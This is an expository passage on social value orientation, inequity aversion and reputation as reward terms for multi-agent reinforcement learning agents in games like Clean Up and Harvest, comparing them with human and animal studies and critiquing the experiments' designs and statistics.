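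Favouritism could instead carry over from experience. A second set of agents could train with colours that mark who shares rewards with whom, then take the same test with random colours. If only these agents favour their own colour, they have learned to use a label that predicted shared interests and have kept doing so after it stopped being useful. People may do the same, since they come to the laboratory after years in families, classes and teams where membership mattered. Son and colleagues name group identity as a subject for future research, and their existing agents would allow a first check. Each agent sees its partner's number as five binary digits, and the first digit splits the population into two arbitrary halves, so one could test whether agents treat partners from their own half better.

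## Social value orientation

Baker's agents learned to cooperate after training in which each had a stake in the others' points. Social psychologists explain some human cooperation similarly. People who seem to act against their own interest in a game may care about more than their own payoff. This idea belongs to interdependence theory, which John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced in 1959 and, according to the handbook chapter *Interdependence theory*, stated more comprehensively in 1978. In this theory, the rules of a game determine the given matrix, which contains the payoffs the players actually receive. Each player converts it into an effective matrix, which shows how much that player values each outcome, and uses it to choose.

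### One dilemma, four effective matrices

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much the conversion can change. The table gives the value of each outcome to players who care about different things.

| Player's choice / other's choice | Own payoff | Both payoffs added | Other's payoff | Own payoff minus other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 48 | 96 | 48 | 0 |
| Cooperate / defect | 12 | 62 | 50 | −38 |
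| Defect / cooperate | 50 | 62 | 12 | 38 |
| Defect / defect | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Psychologists call these four types individualistic, prosocial, altruistic and competitive. For an individualist, the effective matrix is the same as the given one, and defection dominates. Cooperation dominates for a prosocial player (96 against 62, and 62 against 50) and for an altruist (48 against 12, and 50 against 25). A competitor has even more reason to defect than an individualist.

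Most people fall somewhere between these types. A person's social value orientation is the weight they give to their own outcome relative to someone else's, and researchers usually express it as an angle θ. In the simplest version, an outcome is worth

$$\text{own payoff} \times \cos\theta + \text{other's payoff} \times \sin\theta.$$

An individualist has an angle of 0°, a prosocial person 45°, an altruist 90° and a competitor −45°.

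With the payoffs above, defection dominates below about 3° and cooperation dominates above about 27°. Between these angles, the better choice depends on what the other player does. At 15°, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 58.8 and defecting 51.4, but against a defector, cooperating is worth 24.5 and defecting 30.6. A player at 15° will therefore cooperate only if they expect the other to. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues note in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* that orientation also predicts what people expect from others. Prosocial people may therefore cooperate partly because they are more optimistic about others, and a weight on other players' rewards would not give an agent that optimism.

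### Measuring orientation in people

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced the slider measure, which consists of six choices about dividing money with a stranger. In one of them, the person keeps an amount between 50 and 100 and the other gets 150 minus that amount. In another, the person receives 85 in any case and decides whether the other gets 15, 85 or something in between. The score is

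$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar A_o - 50}{\bar A_s - 50}\right),$$

where $\bar A_s$ is the average amount for oneself and $\bar A_o$ the average amount for the other. Someone who always takes as much as possible, but is generous when it costs nothing, averages 92.5 for themselves and 55.8 for the other. Their score is arctan(5.8/42.5), or about 7.8°, which was the most common score in the study.

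Scores above 57.15° count as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and those below −12.04° as competitive. The boundaries are uneven because the six items cover only part of the possible range; a perfect altruist, for example, scores 61.39°. Across the slider and two older measures, about 59 per cent of the 56 participants were prosocial, about 35 per cent were individualistic and a few were competitive.

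When 46 people took the slider twice, a week apart, their angles correlated at .915 and 89 per cent stayed in the same category. The slider agreed with the older measures about as well as could be expected, given how much the older measures' own results varied between sessions. However, all three measures ask people to divide money, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard the methods are too similar for this agreement to be strong evidence of validity.

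The link with actual cooperation is much weaker. Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people take the measure and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma, and the correlation between angle and cooperation was .239. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies and found a correlation of .30, so orientation accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in cooperation. The correlation was .39 when researchers did not pay participants and .23 when they did. It was slightly higher in games where people contribute something (.29), as agents do in Clean Up, than in games where they take from a common stock (.22), as in Harvest.

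The word "prosocial" also covers two motives: wanting the largest total for both parties and wanting both to get the same. Most choices in the slider's main items don't distinguish these motives, so Murphy and colleagues added nine items that do. Of 79 consistently prosocial people, 54 per cent were closer to wanting equality and 45 per cent to wanting the largest total. So someone designing a prosocial agent has to choose which motive to put into its reward.

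### The reward angle

A year before the study of reputation in Clean Up, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built social value orientation into learning agents. They defined the reward angle of agent i as

$$\theta(\vec R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, smoothed over recent steps, and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average for the rest of the group. Each agent also has a target angle, $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$, which is its orientation. Training maximises the discounted sum of

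$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(\vec R)\right|,$$

so the agent keeps its full reward from apples but pays a penalty, with weight w, for missing its target.

Suppose an agent's recent reward is 6 and the others average 2. Its reward angle is arctan(2/6), which is 18.4° or 0.32 radians. If its target is 45° (0.79 radians), it misses by 0.46 radians. With the weight of 0.1 that McKee and colleagues used in Clean Up, the penalty is about 0.046 per step. They give the orientations in degrees and don't state the unit of the penalty, but radians seem more likely because a penalty in degrees would be 2.7 per step. That is more than the reward from two and a half apples, and would far outweigh what the agent gains by eating. The calculations below therefore assume radians.

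The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, not their size. An agent with 600 among others with 200 has the same reward angle as the agent with 6. A group meets a 45° target as well when everyone earns one apple as when everyone earns a hundred. A 45° target therefore corresponds to wanting equality, one of the two prosocial motives, and adds no reward for a larger total.

### Uniform and mixed populations

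McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing groups of five for 1,000-step episodes of either Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which each patch of apples regrows independently. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four each with orientations of 0° (individualistic), 45° (prosocial) and 90° (altruistic). They also trained 80 mixed populations, in which orientations varied around an average of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°, with standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°.

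The table shows the average total return of a group after training. Equality ranges from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents get the same amount.

| Population | Clean Up: return | Clean Up: equality | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| Uniform, 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| Uniform, 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
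| Mixed, average 15° | −0.1 | 0.34 | 553.4 | 0.90 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 2.0 | 0.40 | 658.7 | 0.94 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 | 764.1 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 | 860.9 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

In Clean Up, the mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much reward as the uniformly altruistic ones, and the reward was spread far more evenly among their agents. McKee and colleagues concluded that diversity helps. They also compared median returns, which a few high-scoring agents can't inflate, and the mixed populations had higher medians in both games (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up).

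This comparison doesn't isolate diversity, because there were no uniform populations at 75°. The mixed populations with that average could have succeeded because of the variety of their orientations or because of the average. At 45°, where both kinds of population exist, mixing added about 5 apples in Clean Up and 98 in HarvestPatch, which is little compared with the effect of a higher average. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of orientations was associated with slightly higher medians in HarvestPatch when the average orientation was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Clean Up. Four uniform populations at 75° in each game would have largely settled the question.

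In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of their DeepMind team's work, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) write that the variation in the agents' behaviour matches the predictions of interdependence theory. They add that evolution may select for such diversity, though the experiment involved no selection. The mixture that did best has little in common with a human group. An agent with a target of 75° avoids the penalty only when the others earn, on average, 3.7 times as much as it does, whereas none of the preference rankings that Murphy and colleagues found in their participants put the altruistic option first.

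The claim that orientation shapes behaviour in ways that nobody programmed is better supported. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game, with an average angle of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. In Clean Up, agents with higher angles removed more waste and more often left for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple of a patch and kept further away from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch. The reward function contains no term for cleaning early or keeping a distance, so the agents must have learned these habits as ways to reach their target.

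### Prosocial agents that left the river dirty

Agents labelled prosocial earned 1.1 apples per episode in Clean Up, hardly more than the selfish ones. Either the penalty was too weak to change their behaviour, or a 45° target isn't what psychologists mean by a prosocial orientation.

The penalty was probably too weak. McKee and colleagues chose its weight by testing several values on populations of only altruists and keeping the one that gave the highest total return. That weight may not suit agents with other targets. If no rewards are negative, the reward angle lies between 0° and 90°, so a prosocial agent, whose target is 45°, can miss by at most 45°, while an altruist can miss by 90°. With a weight of 0.1, the largest penalty per step is 0.079 for the prosocial agent and 0.157 for the altruist. A prosocial agent that eats one apple every 10 steps earns 0.1 per step, which is more than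 its largest possible penalty.

But a larger weight would not necessarily have made the agents clean, because a 45° target rewards equality at any level of income. HarvestPatch provides some evidence for this. Its prosocial populations had the highest equality (0.97), so they were presumably paying little or no penalty, yet they still exhausted patches and earned only 13 per cent more than the selfish populations. Multiplying a penalty close to zero by a larger weight gives agents little reason to leave the last apple. In Clean Up, nobody has earned anything at the start of an episode, so the formula for the reward angle divides zero by zero and gives no value. If the program treats the angle as 0°, agents have some incentive to get apples growing, but if it treats it as 45°, prosocial agents already meet their target while the river is still polluted.

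Both faults probably contributed, but a researcher could test the tuning separately by repeating the search for the best weight with populations at 45°. If no weight produces cleaning, the target itself is at fault. Earlier results suggest that a concern for others can work in Clean Up if it takes the size of rewards into account. The inequity penalty of Hughes and colleagues, which grows with the gap in earnings, worked there, and so did Baker's reward sharing.

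The altruistic populations earned a lot, but most of it went to a few agents. Kelley and Thibaut had noticed something similar in games on paper. In some, when one player acts for the other's benefit, the other does better to look after their own payoff than to be altruistic too. For example, in a made-up version of Clean Up, two players each choose to clean or eat. If one cleans and the other eats, the eater gets 10 and the cleaner gets nothing. If both eat, they get 1 each, and if both clean, they get nothing. Cleaning never harms the other player and helps them a lot if they eat, so two altruists both clean and get nothing.

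Agents that learn together can avoid this outcome by specialising. McKee and colleagues attribute the unequal returns to this specialisation, with most agents working for the group while a few ate, a form of the lazy-agent problem. They describe the eaters as carrying the "burden" of being selfish against their own preferences. The burden was probably light, because even an agent with a target of 90° keeps the full reward for every apple it eats. If one agent ate most of the 564 apples in a 1,000-step episode, it earned around half an apple per step and incurred a penalty of at most 0.157. In psychology, an altruist gives its own payoff no weight, so the label "altruistic" was as loose as "prosocial".

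### Weights instead of a target

Three years later, some of the same researchers used the weighted sum from interdependence theory in place of the target. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave each agent the reward

$$\hat r^i = r^i\cos\theta^i + \bar r^{-i}\sin\theta^i.$$

At 45°, an agent with 6 points among others averaging 2 now receives 0.71 × 8 = 5.7, and if everyone's points double, so does its reward. This agent gains from a larger total and is indifferent to how it is divided, so it has the other prosocial motive. The same label and angle therefore refer to different motives in the two studies, which is an example of the jingle fallacy. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) avoids this confusion by combining altruism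 and fairness as separate elements.

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in three two-player games. Players walk around collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs that depend on what they have collected. A player with three green items and one red counts as cooperating with probability 0.75. In all three games, agents with different angles collected clearly different mixtures, and those with higher angles cooperated more. Four agents trained without an orientation behaved much alike.

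The result also held in a five-player game in which agents ate mushrooms. Some mushrooms reward only the eater, and some mainly reward the other players. Eating an orange mushroom reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys some of the mushrooms that everyone wants. Agents with high angles ate more of the kinds that benefited others, while agents with low or negative angles ate the kind that rewards only the eater and even the orange kind.

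Madhushani and colleagues also examined whether training with such varied partners prepares an agent for unfamiliar ones. They froze the trained agents, trained a new, purely selfish agent against them, and tested it with partners it had never encountered. In a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation brings a high reward but a lone cooperator gets nothing, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected against everyone.

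The effective matrix explains this failure. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. With these payoffs, cooperation dominates for any player with an angle above about 34°, and defection dominates below about 14°. All four angles lie outside that interval, so the frozen agents had no need to respond to their partners' behaviour. Two always cooperated and two always defected, and a selfish newcomer does best to defect against both kinds. Agents with angles between 14° and 34° would have had a reason to respond to their partners, but they do best by cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators. This is the opposite of reciprocity, which would have to come from the repetition of the game.

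Newcomers trained with the varied partners gained little in dealing with strangers. On a scale from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, they scored 0.876 in the stag hunt, while those trained with selfish partners scored 0.856. In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomers trained with selfish partners did better, scoring 0.777 against 0.738. They also did better in Chicken, a game in which the worst outcome is for both players to defect. The evidence that orientation produces varied behaviour is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that this variety makes other agents more adaptable.

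### Orientations that agents learn

In these experiments the designer chose the angles. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, let agents learn them. Each agent decides at every step what share of its reward to keep and what shares to give to the others. The shares an agent receives make up its orientation. In an example with three agents, the first one's reward is

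$$0.6\,r_1 + 0.2\,r_2 + 0.2\,r_3.$$

If this agent cleans and earns nothing while the other two earn 10 each, it receives 4, so it now gains by cleaning. The agents first learn from the rewards they have received, then play again with their new policies. Each giver then changes its shares in whatever direction raises its own earnings from the environment.

An agent thus learns to give only if the gift changes the recipient's behaviour to the giver's advantage, so sharing works more like an incentive than like concern for others. The results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma support this reading, because two agents trained with this method learned to cooperate and then stopped sharing once cooperation was stable. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from a cooperative to an individualistic orientation. The agents gave up their prosocial orientation when it was no longer useful, although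 in people such an orientation is supposed to be a lasting preference.

Li and colleagues also constrained the orientations by design, limiting how many roles the agents could develop. For the prisoner's dilemma, they set the limit to one because they knew that the best outcome requires both players to cooperate. Two competing methods that also learn to share rewards but have no mechanism for roles reached cooperation quickly and then lost it. The roles may therefore have contributed as much to the outcome as the orientations did.

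### A trait should carry over to a new game

De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) point out in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* that the slider's central premise is that orientation is a stable trait. This is why a correlation of .30 is informative even though it is small. How people divide money in one task helps to predict what they do in another.

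The experiments with learning agents did not test whether an agent that has become prosocial in one game will act prosocially in the next. Madhushani and colleagues found the same order of behaviour in several games, but they trained new agents for each, so their result shows only that a weight on others' rewards has similar effects wherever a designer adds it. The reward function shapes the policy only during training, so an agent that has stopped learning carries its orientation into a new game only to the extent that its network has learned something general about other agents' welfare. Some newer work does not treat orientation as a trait. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) recalculates the orientation angle at every moment from the movements of two agents approaching a point where their paths cross.

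Language models come closer to a proper test because they can play a new game without further training. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives models an orientation and compares the resulting angle with their choices in a game where two players alternately take or pass. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), selfish model players asked for more than they offered in trades far more often than prosocial ones did. Selfish agents in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) also more often delivered less than they had promised. However, a model that has been told what character it has may simply be acting out that description.

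Agents that learn from scratch don't have this problem, but moving one from Clean Up to a game with mushrooms would reveal little about its orientation, because it has never seen a mushroom. A fairer test would train each agent on many games, keeping its weight on others' rewards the same throughout, and hold back one game built from familiar objects. In that game, the agent might choose between two piles of apples, one larger for itself and the other larger for its neighbour, much as people do on the slider. If agents with higher angles more often chose the pile that favoured the neighbour, without any training on that choice, orientation would have predicted their behaviour as a trait should. The researcher should also include agents that were rewarded in training for giving way, for an unrelated reason such as avoiding collisions, because they might leave the larger pile to a neighbour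 without putting any weight on its reward.

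## Fairness and reputation

Just over half of the prosocial people Murphy and colleagues tested leaned towards equal outcomes rather than the largest total. Economists model this preference as inequity aversion, a dislike of earning less or more than others. Hughes and colleagues built it into agents for Clean Up and Harvest in 2018. In 2021, McKee and colleagues gave agents in Clean Up a reward of almost the same form and called it a concern for reputation. Fairness and reputation are different motives in people, so it matters whether we can distinguish them by the agents' behaviour.

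### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the standard model of inequity aversion in 1999. In the version that Hughes and colleagues use, player i in a group of N values an outcome at

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i S_i - \beta_i L_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the player's own payoff, $S_i$ its average shortfall and $L_i$ its average lead. To find the shortfall, add up how far each richer player is ahead and divide by N − 1, the number of other players. To find the lead, add up how far each poorer player is behind and divide by the same number.

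Suppose five players earn 12, 8, 6, 4 and 0. The player with 6 is 6 points behind one player and 2 behind another, so its average shortfall across the four others is 8/4 = 2. It is also 2 points ahead of one player and 6 ahead of another, for an average lead of 2. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a weight of α = 5 on the shortfall and β = 0.05 on the lead. With these weights, the outcome is worth 6 − 5 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = −4.1 to this player.

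| Payoff | Average shortfall | Average lead | Penalty for being behind | Penalty for being ahead | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 11.625 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.175 | 2.825 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | −4.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 17.5 | 0.05 | −13.55 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 0 | −37.5 |

Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, though Hughes and colleagues note that the evidence for this is mixed. The agents' 100-to-1 ratio between these two aversions came from a search for good results in the games, not from measurements of people.

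With a large α, a player can gain by fining someone richer. Suppose the player with 6 points uses the fining beam, giving up 1 point to take 50 from the player with 12. Their payoffs become 5 and −38. The player who fired is now behind only the player with 8, and the outcome's value to that player rises from −4.1 to about 0.6, even though the player has lost 1 point and the group has lost 51.

### Comparing rewards over time

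The formula compares payoffs at the end of a game, but agents in Clean Up eat their apples at different moments. A comparison at a single step would make whichever agent had just eaten look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running sum of its rewards,

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t,$$

where γ is the discount factor and λ is another number below 1 that makes old rewards fade faster. At every step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the two penalties, which now compare these sums. Each agent can also observe everyone's sum.

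The penalties recur at every step, so even a β of 0.05 can have a large effect. Suppose the sums fade by 3 per cent a step and the discount factor is 0.99. An apple's contribution to the eater's sum starts at 1, then falls to 0.97, 0.94 and so on. If the eater stays ahead of all four others, the extra penalties total about 1.26 after discounting, which is more than the reward of 1 for eating the apple, so an agent that is well ahead loses by eating another one. By the same calculation, an agent with α = 5 that stays behind a neighbour loses more than 31 points for each apple the neighbour eats.

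### Which aversion helped in which game

In Clean Up, only aversion to being ahead led agents to clean more. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent that is behind can fine agents in the orchard, which may push them to try something else but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, aversion to being behind helped much more than aversion to being ahead. A single agent among five with an aversion to being behind was enough to make the harvest sustainable. This agent fined others when and where they overharvested. Aversion to being ahead brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an agent's lead is a poor guide to when it should hold back, because the lead depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly.

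When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared in both games. The aversions thus seem to work partly by immediately penalising behaviour whose harm comes much later. This finding is as much about learning as about fairness, because another immediate penalty, such as one for eating the last apple in a patch, might work just as well.

The agents in Harvest ate far more apples, but fines cancelled out much of the gain in points. It also isn't certain that the fines worked as punishments for overharvesting. The penalty gives an agent a reason to fine whoever is ahead, including a neighbour that has merely been lucky. Hughes and colleagues point out that avoiding the policing agent in Harvest may happen to be cooperative. Agents that keep their distance from it leave the apples near it alone.

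### "Envy" and "guilt"

Hughes and colleagues write that their two aversions may "colloquially" be seen as simplified models of envy (at being behind) and guilt (at being ahead), and they later call some of their agents "guilty". These words would tell us more than α and β do if they helped us predict behaviour that we could not predict from the two numbers.

The penalty for being ahead differs from guilt in two ways. People feel guilty about something they have done, and most would not feel guilty about winning a lottery, but the formula gives an agent the same penalty whether apples happened to grow beside it or it took them from a neighbour. Guilty people also want to make amends to whoever they harmed, whereas the agent's penalty falls by the same amount whichever poorer agent it helps. The penalty for being behind also differs from envy, which usually includes a wish for what the other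 person has. This penalty shrinks just as much when everyone ahead of the agent loses a point as when the agent gains one, so an observer could equally well call the motive spite.

Hughes and colleagues tested the aversions in three small games in which two players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it to give the other player apples, even in a game where the apples came out of their own supply. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained none by doing so. Selfish agents never had a reason to press. People in similar experiments usually give away between 10 and 50 per cent of their money, so this is useful evidence that the formula reproduces some laboratory behaviour, but α and β already predict all of these results.

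A researcher could test whether an agent has anything closer to guilt by giving it the same lead in two ways, once as a windfall and once by letting it take a neighbour's apples. The formula predicts the same response to both. Until an agent behaves differently in the two cases, "guilt" and "envy" are only convenient names for parameters.

### Judging another agent's rewards by one's own

The agents of Hughes and colleagues could see everyone's running total of rewards, whereas people have to judge from the outside how well others are doing. Mohamed and colleagues removed this advantage. Each of their agents trains a network to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next, then applies the network to another agent's observations and actions. This estimates what the first agent would have earned in the other's place, and the estimate replaces the other's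 true reward in the inequity penalties.

Mohamed and colleagues connect this with psychology's distinction between cognitive empathy, which is working out how someone else is doing, and motivational empathy, which is wanting to help. Earlier agents had a substitute for wanting to help, but they were given information about how others were doing and didn't have to work it out.

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that used the estimates earned more in total than those that saw true rewards, and their worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In Harvest, the agents that saw true rewards earned more in total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

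Much of this accuracy comes from all agents in the main experiments getting the same reward for the same event. If one agent gained nothing from apples, the others would still count it as well off after it ate some, because they would be projecting their own tastes onto it. Human empathy often fails in the same way. During training, the agents also receive the others' complete observations and actions, which is more than a person could see from outside.

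Mohamed and colleagues added a running record of each agent's estimated rewards that carries over from one episode to the next and gives less weight to the gains of an agent that has been ahead. They tested it in Escape Room, a game in which some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave. The agents took turns at the lever instead of always leaving it to the same ones. Nothing in their reward depended on reputation, so sharing such a job is not by itself evidence that agents care about reputation.

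### Cucumbers and grapes

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether animals that react to unequal treatment are reacting to the inequality itself. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published an experiment in which two capuchin monkeys in adjacent cages exchanged tokens for food. When one monkey received a grape and the other a piece of cucumber for the same token, the monkey offered cucumber more often refused to trade or rejected the food, sometimes by throwing it at the experimenter. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists later reports of inequity aversion in macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs.

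However, a monkey that has just seen a grape may be disappointed with cucumber whether or not another monkey gets the grape. Experimenters can check this by putting the grape in an empty cage, or by showing both monkeys a grape and then giving both cucumber. If the monkeys object to inequality, they should refuse cucumber more often when a partner receives the grape.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combines the original data from 23 studies of this kind, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. The table shows its estimates converted into changes in the odds that an animal refuses.

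| Comparison | Change in odds of refusal | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| A partner does better, against all other conditions | +29% | −3% to +72% |
| A better reward is on show, against none on show | +67% | +11% to +160% |
| A partner does better, against a better reward merely on show | 0% | −32% to +41% |

The bottom row isolates the effect of social comparison, and the best estimate is no effect. Ritov and colleagues preregistered only the top comparison; the other two were exploratory. The intervals are also wide. For capuchins alone, the bottom-row estimate is a 39 per cent increase, but it comes from 30 monkeys in three studies, and the interval runs from a 14 per cent decrease to more than a doubling. The analysis therefore undermines the claim that these experiments demonstrated inequity aversion, but it can't show that animals lack it.

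It also left out dogs, because researchers usually count how many times a dog obeys before it stops, which doesn't fit an accept-or-reject format. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) reports that dogs don't mind getting a worse reward than a partner but respond badly to getting nothing while the partner is rewarded.

Both causes seem to influence people. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. People rejected many unfair offers from a computer, even though no other person would have benefited, but they rejected more when a person made the offer.

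The empty-cage control would be easy to run on agents. Many of them predict their future rewards, so "disappointment" can be defined exactly as a reward below the prediction. A researcher could let a neighbour eat five apples in front of a trained agent, then make five apples vanish without anyone eating them. If the agent fires its beam equally often in both cases, it is responding to the loss of apples rather than to the neighbour's gain. The control is worth running even on agents with an inequity penalty, because a policy that learned from comparisons might rely on a simpler sign, such as an empty orchard.

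### A reputation reward in Clean Up

A person's reputation is what others think of them, and it matters because others treat them accordingly. McKee and colleagues represented a concern with reputation in Clean Up by the intrinsic reward

$$r_i = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}}-\bar c,0),$$

where $c_{\text{self}}$ is a count of the agent's recent cleaning, which fades by 3 per cent a step, and $\bar c$ is the group average. Each agent had its own α between 2.4 and 3.0 and its own β between 0.16 and 0.20. With α = 2.7, an agent with a count of 2 in a group averaging 6 loses 10.8 points in a single step, the value of almost eleven apples. With β = 0.18, an agent with a count of 10 in the same group loses only 0.72.

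McKee and colleagues argue that the agents "do not live off intrinsic reward" because they received less of it than of ordinary reward. But this intrinsic reward is never above zero, so the comparison is weak evidence about its influence, which depends on how large a penalty the agents avoid by cleaning.

The researchers trained 120 agents, each with its own network, for each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, an agent received information about everyone's cleaning. In the anonymous condition, it received this information only about agents within nine squares. The researchers then divided each population into 24 groups of five and recorded seven episodes per group.

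The human experiment had 120 participants, also in 24 groups of five. Every group played seven rounds with identifiable players and seven with anonymous players, and half of the groups played the anonymous rounds first. In the identifiable rounds, each player had a unique colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had cleaned. In the anonymous rounds, the other players all looked alike and participants saw only their own bar.

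McKee and colleagues used the agents to predict how human groups would organise the work. They measured turn-taking by counting the turns others took at the river between one member's visits. A group scores 0 if the same member takes every turn and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. Territoriality is high when members clean separate parts of the river. The agents took turns more and were less territorial when they were identifiable, and the human groups changed in the same directions.

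### How close the match was

The match looks much weaker when we compare the sizes of the changes. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average in the anonymous condition, then in the identifiable one. The F ratio compares the variation between conditions with the variation left over.

| Measure | Agents | People | F, agents | F, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per group | 339 → 604 | 982 → 1,227 | 2,030.3 | 89.4 |
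| Steps spent cleaning | 299 → 422 | 337 → 396 | 1,090.7 | 199.4 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.36 | 432.0 | 138.4 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 758.3 | 29.4 |

An F ratio grows with the amount of data as well as with the effect, so it doesn't measure effect size. Here the amounts of data were nearly equal, and the ratios can be converted into shares of variation. Excluding stable differences between groups, the condition accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in turn-taking among agents and 9 per cent among people. The average score rose by 0.19 in agents and 0.04 in people.

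A turn-taking score of 0.62 is also close to the score expected by chance, which is about 0.59 if each of the five members is equally likely to take the next turn at the river regardless of who went last. The identifiable agents scored well above this, but the human groups were near it in both conditions. The exact baseline depends on how equally the members share the turns and on whether anyone can take two in a row. McKee and colleagues could calculate it for each episode by shuffling the order of turns many times while keeping each member's number of turns the same. If the real order scores no higher than the shuffled ones, people shared the cleaning without rotating.

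The fall in territoriality may have a similar cause. When all five members visit the river and cover more than five squares, the territoriality score equals 1 divided by the average number of members who visited each square. A score of 0.42 corresponds to about 2.4 visitors per square, and 0.36 to about 2.8. If more members visit the same parts of the river, territoriality falls and the turn-taking score tends to rise. The successful predictions about where and when people clean may therefore follow largely from one simpler change, that more of the group does some cleaning.

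McKee and colleagues also estimate that turn-taking accounts for 71 of the 245 points that human groups gained from being identifiable, and for 124 of the 265 points that agents gained. These estimates rest on correlations, and groups in which everyone helps would score higher on both turn-taking and points.

Another limitation of the statistics for agents is that all 120 agents in a condition learned together in one population, so the 24 groups may share habits that arose by chance in that training run. The F ratio shows that the two populations differed reliably, but several independent runs per condition would be needed to show whether new populations would differ in the same way.

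A match in direction is still informative, since the human groups could have divided the river into territories when they were identifiable. It rules out mechanisms that predict the opposite, but several others predict the same changes. People who see the bars may want an equal share of the work, may copy the average, or may notice that nobody has cleaned for a while. In a questionnaire, participants reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.03 against 1.82 on a seven-point scale). This supports a role for reputation in people, but not the claim that people and the agents responded for the same reason.

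### One formula, two names

The reputation reward has the same form as inequity aversion, but with cleaning in place of earnings. Both subtract one penalty for being below the others and another for being above them, with separate weights. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that their function resembles earlier ones, including Fehr and Schmidt's.

The two formulas differ slightly in that the Fehr-Schmidt formula compares a player with each of the others, while the reputation formula compares the player with the average. In a group with scores of 12, 8, 6, 4 and 0, the player with 6 receives no penalty under the reputation formula because 6 is the average, but receives both penalties under the Fehr-Schmidt formula. When a player is above or below everyone else, the two formulas give proportional penalties, which are identical if the average excludes that player.

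In Clean Up, agents who clean more than the rest of their group also tend to earn less, because they can't be at the river and in the orchard at once. Among the human players, someone who cleaned for ten more steps than their group's average collected about ten fewer apples than average. An agent that dislikes having higher earnings than the others ("guilt") will therefore leave the orchard for the river, and so will an agent that dislikes doing less cleaning than the others ("concern for reputation"). An observer would have little chance of telling them apart from their behaviour in this game alone.

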